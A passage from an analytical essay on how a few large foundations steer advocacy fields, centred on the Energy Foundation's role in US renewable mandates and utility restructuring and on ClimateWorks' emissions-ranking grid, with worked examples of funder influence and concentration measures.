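# How a few large funders set strategy in climate advocacy and AI safety

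## How a large funder can steer a field

Climate advocacy groups campaign for laws, regulations and business practices that cut greenhouse gas emissions. AI safety organizations do research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many groups in both fields are nonprofits with little to sell, so they depend on donations, and a small number of philanthropies have supplied much of the money. These funders tend to gain some say over how the groups use it. People in both fields have argued for years about how much influence the funders have and whether it helps or harms the work.

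A foundation holds a stock of money, usually from one rich donor or family, and gives part of it away each year as grants. Each grant has an amount, a term and a stated purpose, and the purpose matters because it can limit how the recipient uses the money. In August 2008, the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder of environmental work, gave $10,000 for twelve months to an association of environmental foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *Environmental Grantmakers Association* page classes this grant as project support, for strategic planning. The same page lists general operating support for the association, which is money the recipient may spend as it sees fit. A group with general operating support can change its plans partway through the year, instead of having to deliver a particular project.

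Some large foundations prefer to leave the choice of grantees to specialists, so they give money to a regranting organization, which pools it with other funders' money and decides who gets it. Foundations like these gave ClimateWorks $1.3 billion and the Energy Foundation $940 million from 2008 on, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*. This arrangement saves each foundation from hiring its own experts, but it also means that one staff makes choices that several staffs might have made differently.

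Whoever chooses what to fund works from a theory of change, an account of how spending leads to a result. For example, a funder might pay engineers to help a government write efficiency standards for refrigerators, expecting that the new refrigerators will use less electricity, utilities will build fewer power plants, and emissions will fall. Two people who both want lower emissions can disagree about every earlier step.

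### Strategic philanthropy and spread betting

Funders also disagree about whose theory of change should govern a grant. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, and Hal Harvey, who directed its environment program, are leading advocates of strategic philanthropy. The strong form of this approach has the funder choose both the goal and the strategy, then select grantees to carry it out. Brest's *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents* (2015) asks only for clear goals, a strategy based on evidence, and enough monitoring to correct course, which allows the grantee to write the strategy.

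The best reason for the strong form is that some results need a mix of skills that no existing group has. Hewlett wanted to cut pollution from heavy construction equipment. No organization had made this a major goal or could have done it alone, so the foundation made separate grants to groups that knew the technology, the health effects and the federal rules, much as a general contractor hires carpenters and electricians. Brest reports that the approach worked. A funder that had only given money to three good environmental groups, without assigning them parts of the project, would probably have failed.

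Brest also wants funders to judge grants by their expected return, which depends on how large the benefit would be, how likely it is, and what the grant costs. At a 2014 conference, James Wilsdon, a professor at the University of Sussex, called it shocking that foundations had spent half a billion dollars on climate efforts with at best a 5 to 10 percent chance of success. Brest's answer is that a huge potential benefit can make a grant worthwhile even if it will probably fail.

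Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation policy director, accept the long odds but draw a different lesson. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, they recommended spread betting, which means funding many different organizations and approaches because nobody knows which will work. They argue that an issue can sit untouched for years and then move within weeks, and that opponents learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, was effective until everyone did it. A tactic's success in the last fight is therefore weak evidence that it will work in the next. MoveOn, an online campaigning group that started in 1998, met years of skepticism because its members' repeated small actions looked nothing like the work of familiar membership organizations. Teles and Schmitt consider failing to fund an odd strategy that turns out to suit the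 moment as big a loss as funding one that fails. They acknowledge that most of the effort will have no connection to the final outcome, and say funders have to tolerate that.

Ten independent campaigns with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A single campaign with all the money would need odds better than 65% to beat that. But this assumes that each of the ten keeps its 10% chance on a tenth of the budget. If a law has no chance until a coalition reaches a certain size, ten small campaigns will all fail and the concentrated bet is right. The choice between spreading money and concentrating it therefore depends heavily on whether effort has to cross some threshold, and on how well anyone can tell beforehand which approach could work. *Assessing Advocacy*, a reply to Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is more hopeful than they are about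 predicting what could work. It gives funders nine conditions, from effective champions to favorable timing, for comparing campaigns before they pay for them.

The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Brest quotes Teles and Schmitt at length, agrees that funders of advocacy must pick grantees differently from funders of clinics or schools, and accepts trial and error where nobody can yet define the problem. Harvey has publicly warned grantmakers against "program omniscience" and "suffocating process". Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Strategic Philanthropy Crowd* treated this as half an apology because it left the funder in charge. Phil Buchanan, replying to Brest in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, blamed a notion of strategy taken from competitive business, which puts the foundation above everyone else working on the problem. The argument continues, and *Where Strategic Philanthropy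 Went Wrong Webinar Transcript* (2024), from the consultancy FSG, records a discussion of a critique co-written by FSG's Mark Kramer.

### The channels from money to strategy

A funder with a preferred strategy has several ways to make it the field's strategy, and most of them involve no instruction to anybody.

The simplest way for a large funder to steer a field is to choose among groups that already exist. Suppose ten groups have $1 million each, with five pursuing strategy A and five pursuing strategy B. If a funder gives each A group another $1 million, strategy A's share of the field's money rises from half to two-thirds without anyone changing their mind. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, concludes that US climate funders long favored "insider" groups, which negotiate and build coalitions, over "outsider" groups, which organize at the grass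 roots. This tilt is disputed, since Delfin and Tang (2007) examined grants from several of the same foundations and found support for both national centrist organizations and local activists.

When no existing group fits, a funder can start one. The Sandler family's foundation helped create the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and ProPublica, a news organization. Teles and Schmitt approve of this approach because the foundation backed organizations and did not evaluate each activity. Still, a new organization has no earlier strategy to give up, and its founding donor usually has a large say in choosing its first leaders.

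Project grants let a funder steer particular work within a group. In Brest's example, a philanthropist who wants to protect the environment can give unrestricted money to any number of groups. One who wants to protect the greater sage-grouse will find few groups to fund that way, and will otherwise fund only the sage-grouse work of a larger group. The narrower the funder's theory of change, the more restrictions come with the grant. A group can in principle refuse, but Brest concedes that many organizations are in no position to do so because they piece their budgets together from project grants.

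Brest and Harvey, in *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities. Here’s a Solution*, describe Clasp, a nonprofit that helps countries write efficiency standards for appliances. The rational plan for Clasp would be to target the products that use the most power in the largest countries that welcome its help. But its funders each wanted a particular country, product or timetable, so it ended up with some 50 separate projects, and its chief executive could see it missing important opportunities. One dominant funder, or several with a common plan, might have spared Clasp some of this trouble, which is among the better arguments for coordination. Brest and Harvey recommend that funders consult widely, settle on a strategy, and give large multiyear general-support grants to the few groups whose judgment nearly matches theirs. An unrestricted grant can therefore be a sign that the funder and the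 grantee already agree.

Funders also steer a field by talking to one another. The Environmental Grantmakers Association, which received that $10,000, served 230 foundations in the United States, Canada and Europe and existed to help them cooperate. Sharing information saves funders time and duplicate research. It can also leave a group that one funder has refused with no one else to ask, if the other funders have come to share that funder's view. Edouard Morena, a politics lecturer who has written a book on climate foundations, argued in Alliance in 2016 that control by a handful of close-knit foundations inhibits real discussion of the prevailing theory of change.

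Once funders agree on a plan, they can publish it, as the Hewlett Foundation and others did for climate in 2007 with the report *Design to Win*. Other donors can then align their giving with the plan without joining anything. Grantees also read these reports to learn which goals funders will consider. But publishing also lets outsiders challenge the plan, which they couldn't do if funders kept their preferences private.

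When a funder has no published plan, grantees guess what it wants. Teles and Schmitt describe advocates "conditioned by funders" to promise a large change through interim goals, such as a certain number of co-sponsors for a bill, even though successful advocates know that such plans are loose guides at best. After enough rounds of this, grantees offer milestones without being asked.

### A group that guesses

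A hypothetical example shows how much guessing at a funder's preferences can, by itself, influence a group's strategy. A group has a budget of $1 million, with $600,000 from one funder and $400,000 from small donors who will stay whatever happens. The staff prefer strategy B because they think a dollar spent on it does 1.25 times as much good as a dollar spent on strategy A. But they suspect that the funder likes A, and they put the chance that it renews its grant at 90% if they pursue A and 50% if they pursue B.

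With A, next year's expected budget is $400,000 plus 90% of $600,000, or $940,000. With B, it is $400,000 plus 50% of $600,000, or $700,000. If the group thinks B is 1.25 times as good as A, spending $700,000 on B does as much good as spending $875,000 on A. That is less than $940,000, so a group that cares only about its mission drops B even though it thinks B is the better strategy. It would stick with B only if it thought B was more than 1.34 times as good (940 divided by 700).

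Nobody tells the group to pick A, and the funder may not even have a preference. The group picks A because its staff believe this makes renewal more likely, even if the true chance is 90% either way.

A second funder can change the result, depending on what that funder wants:

| Who pays the $600,000 | Expected budget with A | Expected budget with B | Value of B, in dollars spent on A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
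| One funder who seems to favor A | $940,000 | $700,000 | $875,000 | A |
| Two equal funders, one who seems to favor A and one who renews at 90% either way | $940,000 | $820,000 | $1,025,000 | B |
| Two equal funders who both seem to favor A | $940,000 | $700,000 | $875,000 | A |
| One funder who seems to favor A, with a 30% chance that another would replace a lost grant | $958,000 | $790,000 | $987,500 | B |

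If two funders share a plan, the group makes the same choice as it would with one. But a second funder can change that choice without giving any money. With these numbers, a 21% chance that somebody else would step in is enough to make the group choose B.

These calculations probably understate the funder's influence, because they count the possible loss of $600,000 only as a drop in average income. A director who would have to lay off half the staff will fear the loss more than that. A long general-support grant eases the pressure until renewal approaches.

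### Concentration and dependence

Funder concentration is the degree to which a field's money comes from few sources. The simplest measure is the largest funder's share, or the combined share of the largest few. The Herfindahl index includes every funder and is the sum of their squared percentage shares. A field with a single funder, the case closest to a market with one buyer, scores 10,000. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and ten equal funders give 1,000. The index can differ between fields whose largest funders have the same share. A field with two equal funders scores 5,000, while a field with one funder at 50 percent and fifty at 1 percent each scores 2,550.

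Either measure of concentration depends on who counts as a funder. If four equal foundations send all their money through one regranting organization, the field's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,500 when the foundations are counted as the funders and 10,000 when the regrantor is. For questions about strategy, the second figure is usually more informative because the regrantor decides where the money goes.

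Grantee dependence is the share of an organization's income that comes from one funder and that it could not soon replace. It can be low even in a very concentrated field. If one foundation supplies $80 million of the $100 million in grants that a field receives, the concentration index is at least 6,400. If the foundation divides its money equally among twenty groups, each gets $4 million. If each group also raises $36 million from members and other sources, the foundation supplies a tenth of its income, and any of the groups could survive losing that support. Dependence can also be high in a field with low concentration. If twenty equal funders each support a different group and are its only source of income, the index is 500, but every group risks losing all its income if it displeases its funder.

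Dependence therefore has to be checked group by group. Delfin and Tang, in *Elitism, Pluralism, or Resource Dependency*, did this for environmental groups with grants from a selection of California foundations in 2000. The groups that relied most on foundation money were younger, had fewer paying members and did not work on local or toxics issues. The study measured reliance on foundations in general, not on any single one, but it suggests looking at new organizations without a membership to fall back on.

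### Telling influence from selection

Suppose a funder favors strategy A and all of its grantees pursue A. The funder may have led them to adopt it, or may have picked them because they already had. The funder and grantees may also have all turned to A in response to the same event, such as a lost election. An outsider can't tell from a list of grants which of these happened.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tests whether corporate donations influence what nonprofits tell US agencies, which must consider public comments on the rules they propose. The economists collected the comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with donations from the foundations of large American corporations. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had donated to it in the preceding year. Its comments also resembled the company's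 more closely. The study compared the same nonprofit and company just after a gift and at other times, so a standing affinity between the two cannot explain the result.

The evidence still allows two explanations. Under "comments for sale", the nonprofit changes what it says in return for money. Under "comments facilitation", the company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it on a rule and gives it the money it needs to comment. Bertrand and colleagues could not rule out facilitation, but they note that companies would have to target their gifts very precisely for it to explain all the results. They add that facilitation can also do harm, because a regulator who doesn't know about the gift will misread the nonprofit's decision to comment.

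Climate and AI safety funders are harder to study. *Hall of Mirrors* examined corporate donors with business at stake and had thousands of dated texts to compare. A field with a handful of big funders offers no comparable evidence, and its strategies shift over years. Researchers have to use cruder evidence, such as what a group was doing before its first grant, whether it changed course when the funder's plan changed, what similar groups without the money did, and whether it went back to its old ways after the money stopped. Testimony is of limited help because current grantees have a reason to keep quiet and rejected applicants have a reason to complain.

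## The Energy Foundation and the first shared climate strategy, from 1991

In 1991, three large American foundations, Rockefeller, MacArthur and Pew, created the Energy Foundation to regrant money for energy work. The Rockefeller Foundation says the three jointly committed $100 million over ten years, and the MacArthur Foundation says it contributed $50 million itself. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation* lists only $20 million for the 1991 pledge, so the money probably came in stages. Hal Harvey, the advocate of strategic philanthropy, founded the organization with Eric Heitz and ran it through the 1990s.

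Wind and solar power had almost no government support at the time, and the three foundations thought that environmental groups were doing too little about energy. The decisions that mattered were made in state legislatures and utility commissions across the country. Following dozens of these bodies required specialists, and one shared staff could do it for all three foundations. *How Can Foundations Change Public Policy?* (Stokes 2017) explains that the Energy Foundation chose California over Washington for its headquarters because it wanted to work outside the federal government.

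Grantees could now "shop at one source", a phrase Nisbet quotes. A group could write one proposal instead of perhaps three, and the foundations no longer risked paying twice for the same work. But the foundations had different philosophies and networks of grantees, and a group now had fewer chances to find a funder that liked its idea. Suppose a group with an unusual idea had a 30% chance of a grant from each of three foundations deciding independently. Its chance of getting at least one grant would be 66%. If a single staff, equally likely to approve the idea, decided for all three, the chance would drop to 30%, although a successful group might get a larger grant.

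### From utility planning to renewable mandates

The Energy Foundation promoted renewable power and energy efficiency, and its grantees argued for both mainly on economic grounds. They gave officials and utility executives scientific evidence and estimates of savings. According to Nisbet, this helped shift discussion of climate change from large political reforms toward engineering that markets could deliver.

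The foundation wanted to get renewable energy built, but nobody then knew which policies would do it, according to Alan Nogee, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a national advocacy group, and spoke to Stokes. The foundation therefore paid for a "utility advocates network". Regional groups in the network got to know the politicians and regulators in particular states, while national groups supplied shared technical expertise. The foundation regularly brought the groups together to argue about what to propose.

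In California, some of these groups wanted a charge on electricity bills to pay for new technology. Others thought customers would choose cleaner power if someone offered it. A third camp favored the renewable portfolio standard, a law that requires utilities to get a certain share of their electricity from renewable sources by a certain date. In 2006, for example, Arizona set a goal of 15% by 2025. The portfolio standard became the network's main success, and most states now have one.

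Heitz told Stokes, "We don't pretend we can tell grantees what to do," and described the foundation as a forum for debate. Harvey emphasized that it supported groups for years. If they are right, the Energy Foundation practiced the milder form of strategic philanthropy, in which grantees decide much of how to reach the goal. The dispute over utility restructuring is the main reason to doubt this.

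### The bargain over restructuring

American electric utilities had long been regulated monopolies. By the early 1990s, many states required them to do integrated resource planning, in which they compared new power plants with alternatives such as energy efficiency and considered environmental harm. Stokes (2020) writes that advocates who took part in this planning were often winning. Restructuring, usually called deregulation, threatened to end this planning in many states by letting companies compete to sell power. Environmental Working Group's *Utility Deregulation a Bust For Energy Efficiency Programs* (1998) reported that utilities cut their efficiency programs almost in half between 1992 and 1997 as they prepared for competition.

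Environmental groups could fight restructuring or accept it in return for clean energy provisions. The Energy Foundation saw restructuring as an opportunity. Some of the largest groups accepted it on those terms, and The Progressive Populist's *Green Shell* named the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund among them.

California's legislature passed its restructuring law, AB 1890, unanimously in 1996. The utilities had built nuclear plants that they said could not compete in an open market, and the law let them collect up to $28.5 billion from customers for such investments. Customers got an immediate 10% rate cut, but the state financed it with bonds that customers would have to repay. The law also included some incentives for conservation and renewables, largely at NRDC's urging. Wasserman, a fierce critic of the deal, considers these incentives marginal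 at best (*Power Struggle*, 2001).

In 1998, consumer groups gathered more than 700,000 signatures for Proposition 9, a ballot measure that would have restored regulation and blocked the payments to utilities. Ralph Cavanagh, NRDC's energy advocate in San Francisco, helped lead the opposition. Wasserman writes that Cavanagh had the Energy Foundation's support in backing the utilities "at every turn". The energy companies spent $40 million against the measure, while its supporters had $1 million. It lost by 73% to 27%. Over the next three years, wholesale prices soared and the state suffered blackouts. Governor Gray Davis said in 2001 that the state's annual power bill could reach $60 billion, up from $7 billion in 1999.

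Cavanagh had a serious case for the bargain. In E Magazine's *Power Struggle*, he argued that how a state restructured mattered enormously, and that the result would not really be deregulation because parts of the system would remain monopolies. *A Federal Agenda for Electric-Industry Restructuring*, a joint statement published by NRDC, warned that proposals before Congress could make existing problems worse. Its signatories demanded that any law produce both a cleaner environment and lower bills. The old system was also failing California's environmentalists. In 1995, at Southern California Edison's request, federal regulators blocked a state order that would have made utilities buy more than 600 megawatts of renewable power. Anyone who expected restructuring to pass anyway had good reason to bargain for something in return.

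The later crisis does not settle who was right, either. The utilities had left themselves exposed to daily market prices, and Davis blamed the generating companies for price gouging. A restructuring law without those faults might have worked much better. But the consumer groups had warned before the crisis that competition would fail and customers would pay for it.

The Energy Foundation probably did not decide the outcome in California. The utilities spent more than $3.6 million on lobbying for the bill in 1996 alone, and their side's $40 million in 1998 was far more than the $14.3 million the foundation gave out nationwide in 2000. The foundation's money probably did not buy NRDC's position either. Delfin and Tang note that NRDC began as a law firm dependent on foundations but built a membership in the 1980s, after the Ford Foundation turned to other issues, so it could probably have survived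 losing an energy grant. More likely, the foundation found a group whose views it shared and helped that group become the leading environmental voice on the issue. This would still have hurt the consumer groups, who had to explain to voters why a respected environmental organization opposed them.

### What critics knew about pressure

In *American Foundations* (2001), the investigative journalist Mark Dowie made the best-known complaint about the Energy Foundation's influence. He credited the foundation with real accomplishments, but worried that so much leverage in one funding body would create an orthodoxy that was hard to challenge. Bothwell's sympathetic review, also titled *American Foundations* (2002), quotes the harshest passages, in which Dowie calls the environmental law groups that got the largest grants "agents of capitulation" and says that renewable energy activists and consumer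 advocates got "mere crumbs". Nisbet, citing Dowie, writes that the foundation allegedly kept grantees who questioned its policy "on a short lease" (presumably a leash) by warning that they might lose their funding.

Dowie relied on interviews with foundation insiders and the pattern of grants. The grants can support the complaint about crumbs, but supporting the charge of threats would take a witness or a document, and neither Nisbet nor Bothwell names a grantee who was threatened. In a more critical review, *American Foundations*, Johnston objects that Dowie spoke to Harvey but never gives Harvey's side. Wooster (2003), in *Book Review*, lists factual errors by Dowie, such as wrongly naming two men as presidents of the Ford Foundation. Wooster is a hostile reviewer and these errors have nothing to do with energy, but they are a reason not to rely on Dowie alone.

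Better evidence of pressure comes from Ken Ward, an organizer who helped found a coalition against deregulation in New Jersey. The coalition thought opponents could defeat deregulation in several states. In *A Response to "Death of Environmentalism"*, Ward recalls being "dumfounded" to learn that staff at the major energy funders had decided to accept deregulation in exchange for a chance to propose renewable mandates. He writes that foundation staff made clear that funding for energy work depended on going along with this decision.

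This is first-hand testimony of an explicit condition on funding. However, Ward had lost the argument, and names no foundation, official or grant. Ward probably meant the Energy Foundation among others, since Nogee calls it the leading funder of renewable energy work at the time. Most funders would refuse to pay for a campaign against their own strategy, and such a refusal is milder than threatening a group's existing grant. But it matters more when there are few other funders to ask. Pew, one of the Energy Foundation's founders, was an unlikely alternative for opponents of deregulation because it had created a pro-deregulation task force in Boston, according to CounterPunch's *Foundations and the Environmental Movement* (2010).

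### Counting the grants

Delfin and Tang tested the broader charge that foundations favor large, moderate national groups. They took 20 California foundations that described their grants in enough detail, including the Energy Foundation, Hewlett and Packard, and collected 1,118 environmental grants made in 2000, worth $265.9 million. They then compared the number and average size of grants to 22 mainstream national organizations, such as NRDC and the Sierra Club, with those of grants to all other recipients.

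The national groups received 11% of the grants. Their average grant was larger, at $367,000 against $222,000, but the difference was not statistically significant. Delfin and Tang concluded that the foundations did not consistently favor the national groups, and tended to match grants to what each kind of group did well. Their totals also give the share of money by subject:

| Subject of grant | Total | National groups' share of grants | National groups' share of money |
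|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | $265.9 million | 11% | 17% |
| Land conservation | $143.4 million | 13% | 19% |
| Energy and transport | $12.9 million | 8% | 15% |
| Air pollution and climate | $3.2 million | 28% | 45% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that a few national groups get nearly all the money. Stokes cites Dowie's estimate that the 25 largest organizations get 70% of foundation money for the environment, but the 22 national groups in this sample got 17%. The comparison is loose because Delfin and Tang counted local chapters of national groups with the other groups.

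The study provides much less evidence about the Energy Foundation, which supplied about 5% of the money in the sample, compared with Packard's 69%. Delfin and Tang give no separate result for it, but many of the energy and transport grants probably came from it. In that category, the national groups' average grant was about twice as large as the other groups', which fits Dowie's claim about who got the largest grants. But the other groups together received 85% of the category's money.

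The other recipients included research universities, a botanical garden, moderate state groups and Earth First!, which is known for its protests, so money that did not go to NRDC did not necessarily go to anyone who would fight a utility. Delfin and Tang also coded grants by activity. About a fifth of the grants for specific programs paid for direct action and services, but that category combines protest with community services, and national groups were at least as likely as the other recipients to get these grants.

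Even a perfect count could not show whether the Energy Foundation put pressure on its grantees. It could not distinguish a consumer group that dropped its objections to restructuring after a warning and kept its grant from a group that was never warned. It would also leave out groups that never applied because they knew they would be refused. A count from 2000 also misses anyone who lost funding in the fights of the mid-1990s.

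Delfin and Tang did survey grantees, which could in principle have revealed complaints. They wrote to 417 American groups in 2004 and got 117 usable replies. Most respondents said that foundation money had helped most with their finances and program strategy, and had done some harm to their leadership. Groups that depended heavily on foundations answered much like the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that dependent groups lose their independence. But only seven of the 117 worked mainly on air, climate, energy or transport, and all of them had recently received grants.

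### How much credit the foundation can claim

The Energy Foundation takes credit for renewable energy mandates in dozens of states and for launching a wind industry in the Midwest and a solar industry on the West Coast. Philanthropy Roundtable, which does not support its aims, also describes it as influential in around three dozen states.

The best evidence comes from Texas, which passed a restructuring law with renewable energy and efficiency provisions in 1999, under Governor George W. Bush. Stokes used interviews and archives to reconstruct how the law passed, then tested other explanations, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reported. The Energy Foundation had funded two different groups. The Environmental Defense Fund knew the politicians personally and helped shape the policy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, collected petitions at natural food stores and pressured legislators whose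 votes might change. Stokes concluded that the environmental provisions would have failed without years of funding for both groups.

The study covers only one state, and people who worked on a successful campaign tend to remember their own part as decisive. But it tests rival explanations, unlike a list of mandates. It also complicates both sides of the restructuring dispute. The foundation was funding a consumer group in Texas around the time consumer groups in California were complaining about its influence, and its best-documented victory was a mandate attached to a restructuring law, the trade Ward thought was a mistake.

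We cannot generalize from Texas to three dozen states. Inside Climate News' *How Utility Companies and States Shaped America’s Clean Energy Transition* traces what was probably the first such law to Iowa in 1983, eight years before the foundation existed. The idea did not spread until the late 1990s, which fits Stokes's view that the network developed it and carried it from state to state. But once a few states had mandates, others could copy them without a foundation's help, and utilities strongly influenced what passed. The foundation can fairly claim to have kept the idea alive and improved it when few others would fund the work, but its share of the credit for any particular mandate is much less certain. A full account would also subtract whatever efficiency work the states lost when restructuring ended the old planning system, which the foundation's list of achievements omits.

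Several large funders used a design similar to the Energy Foundation's for ClimateWorks in 2008, and they kept paying the Energy Foundation to make strategic choices on their behalf. In 2020, for instance, Hewlett gave it $14 million for one year of general operating support. The Hewlett Foundation's *United States Energy Foundation* page describes the purpose as developing strategies, making grants and monitoring progress toward removing carbon from the US economy.

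## ClimateWorks and its plan to allocate money by tons of emissions, 2007–2012

The Energy Foundation's founders soon had a chance to try its design on a larger scale. By 2007, Hal Harvey had moved to the Hewlett Foundation, and Eric Heitz was still at the Energy Foundation. Both sat on a committee overseeing a plan for worldwide climate philanthropy. A consulting firm wrote the plan, and their two foundations paid for it along with the Packard, Joyce, Oak and Doris Duke foundations.

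California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007) starts from the goal of keeping global warming below 2 degrees Celsius. The consultants calculated that this would require cutting the world's projected 2030 greenhouse gas emissions by 30 billion tons, or about half. They listed possible ways to do this, consulted more than 150 experts, and narrowed the list by urgency, cost and location.

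The consultants treated any measure that would stop people from building coal plants as urgent, because a plant might run for fifty years. They also looked for cheap measures held back by something other than price, such as better insulation, and for expensive technologies that philanthropy could help make cheaper. They left out many mid-priced efficiency improvements because a price on carbon would make these worthwhile without a foundation's help. They chose to focus on the United States, the European Union, China and India, plus the tropical forests of the Amazon, Congo and Indonesia. The remaining measures would cut 11 billion tons, about a third of the target. Foundations were then spending about $200 million a year on climate, and the consultants estimated that their plan needed another $600 million.

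The plan relied heavily on governments adopting a carbon price. Nisbet writes that American foundations had for decades defined climate change mainly as a pollution problem that such a price could solve. The consultants thought that only the timing and design of the price remained to be settled in the United States and Europe. If the United States did not adopt one, the improvements they had left to the market there would have no support from either a carbon price or foundation funding.

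They also ranked some past grants by tons of avoided emissions per dollar of philanthropy. An efficiency program for China's thousand largest industrial energy users came first, with about 500 tons per dollar. Fighting new coal plants in the United States came last, with 17. The Energy Foundation, which had funded work of this kind, supplied the information behind these figures. The figures also include the whole effect of each policy, although governments did the regulating and might have acted without foundation money. Even so, the Chinese program would rank above the coal campaign if its true figure were a tenth as high. A funder who ignored differences of this size could waste a lot of money.

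### A billion dollars and a grid

In 2008, Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation created the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan, with Harvey as chief executive. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*, Hewlett's $500 million commitment was the largest grant in its history, and the three foundations together committed more than $1.1 billion. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Designed to Win Climate Policy Fights* puts Packard's support at $40 million to $60 million a year.

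Inside Philanthropy's *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) estimates that the pledge roughly doubled annual giving to cut emissions, which would mean ClimateWorks had about half of the field's money. Larry Kramer, who became Hewlett's president in 2012, gave a reason for pooling the money. He told Susan Drake Swift of Independent Sector, an association of nonprofits and foundations, that Hewlett knew it could not tackle the problem alone and needed other funders to coordinate with it.

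ClimateWorks paid McKinsey, the management consulting firm, nearly $45 million, mostly to turn *Design to Win* into a detailed strategy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022) puts the amount spent on consultants at $42 million. Either sum is more than twice what ClimateWorks spent on India in its first four years. *Design to Win* had already drawn on McKinsey's estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, so the firm's work was not an independent check on that plan.

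The new strategy divided the world into six regions and the economy into five sectors: power, industry, buildings, transport and forests. For each square in the resulting grid of thirty, the planners estimated how much emissions could fall by 2030. Harvey sketched a simple version for the staff, and the plan became known as the "Sudoku". "Everything is ranked by magnitude, location, and sector," Harvey told the New York Times.

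ClimateWorks Foundation's *2011 Annual Report* prints a later version, which splits buildings and transport into two columns each and adds a row for the rest of the world. Among the regions where ClimateWorks worked, the largest potential cuts were in Chinese industry, at 3.7 billion tons a year, and Chinese power, at 3.6 billion. Indian appliances came to only 0.1 billion. These figures are technical potential, or what a country could cut if it adopted every available measure. They don't measure how willing its government was or how much a grant would help.

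The money reached most local groups indirectly. ClimateWorks funded regional foundations, such as the Shakti Sustainable Energy Foundation in India and the European Climate Foundation, whose staff knew the local politics and chose grantees. Hewlett's money might pass through ClimateWorks and then Shakti before reaching a research group in Delhi. ClimateWorks also funded an expert group for most sectors, including Clasp for appliances, to advise governments on technical rules. By 2011, this network had made more than 2,500 grants.

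Central control let ClimateWorks move money between regions as conditions changed. Its annual spending in China rose from $12.4 million in 2008 to $32.1 million in 2011, while spending in the United States fell slightly. Separate foundations, each with its own regional staff and loyalties, would probably have found this shift harder.

### What a ranking by tons leaves out

A hypothetical example shows how tons can be used to rank grants, and where this goes wrong. A country could save 400 million tons of emissions a year through new efficiency rules. Its regional foundation has three grant proposals and scores each by multiplying the tons at stake by how much the grant would raise the chance of success, then dividing by the cost.

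| Proposal | Cost | Tons a year at stake | Increase in chance of success | Expected tons per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers help write a standard for motors | $2 million | 40 million | 25 percentage points | 5 |
| Lawyers draft a building code | $3 million | 30 million | 20 percentage points | 2 |
| Organizers build public support for all the rules | $2 million | 400 million | Unknown | Blank |

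The foundation funds the engineers first and the lawyers second. It never gets to the organizers because they have no score, which has the same effect as estimating that organizing does nothing. But the organizers would match the engineers if they raised the chance of passing the rules by 2.5 percentage points. If the staff think any increase from zero to ten points is equally likely, the average is five points. That gives the organizers an expected 10 tons per dollar, twice the engineers' score.

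The scores also depend on each other. If the public turns against regulation, the engineers' 25 points might shrink to 5, and their score would drop from 5 tons per dollar to 1. Organizing might prevent this, but its score in the table doesn't include the value of protecting other grants. According to Stokes, the Texas renewable energy provisions needed petitions as well as policy work, and petitions are much harder to score.

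Still, a defender of the grid can object that the organizers' number is a guess that nobody can check. If a funder accepts guesses, every applicant will claim ten points, and the money will go to whoever tells the best story. An estimate for a motor standard can also be wrong, but an engineer can at least count the motors. A funder that wants to keep such guesses out of the ranking could set aside a fixed share of the budget for work it can't score, and judge that work by other means.

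A ranking by tons saved in 2030 also gives little weight to technologies that will matter mainly after 2030. When ClimateWorks and its funders later changed their goal to eliminating net emissions by 2050, Kramer recalled, "all sorts of things suddenly popped up" that they had been ignoring. ClimateWorks then began to work on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

### How closely the money followed the grid

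ClimateWorks did not allocate money strictly by tons. The Sudoku has a column for climate policy, such as a national cap on emissions, but it shows plus signs instead of tons. ClimateWorks explains that a cap would work partly by producing cuts already counted under power, industry and the other sectors. *Design to Win* had also left out the tons for carbon policy, yet recommended spending $90 million to $120 million a year on it, more than a sixth of the total budget.

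ClimateWorks also spent heavily on work that had no score. It put $50 million into advising governments before the 2009 United Nations climate meeting in Copenhagen, which ended without an agreement, and it made major grants to support the US climate bill, which failed in the Senate. The staff could therefore fund unscored work when they believed in it, as they did with treaties and legislation. *Design to Win* had also recommended educating voters, but mainly to help policies pass. If organizers got less money, it was more likely because ClimateWorks expected change to come from experts persuading governments than because organizing had no score.

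The regional budgets did not closely match the available tons, either. The annual report's figures for 2011 allow a rough comparison:

| Region | Possible cut in 2030, billions of tons | Spending in 2011 | Spending per billion tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.6 | $34.8 million | $9.7 million |
| European Union | 2.2 | $16.1 million | $7.3 million |
| India | 2.4 | $8.1 million | $3.4 million |
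| China | 9.6 | $32.1 million | $3.3 million |

The United States got almost three times as much money per possible ton as China. There are decent reasons for this. American salaries are higher, a law passed in Washington might influence other countries, and the United States had many experienced grantees, whereas Shakti was still growing. But each of these reasons is a judgment that somebody at ClimateWorks or one of its funders had to make and could not derive from the Sudoku.

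### The case study

Hewlett and Packard later commissioned a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks' first years from Gayle Peterson, co-founder of the consulting firm pfc Social Impact Advisors. The study is based partly on interviews with staff members, some of whom are not named.

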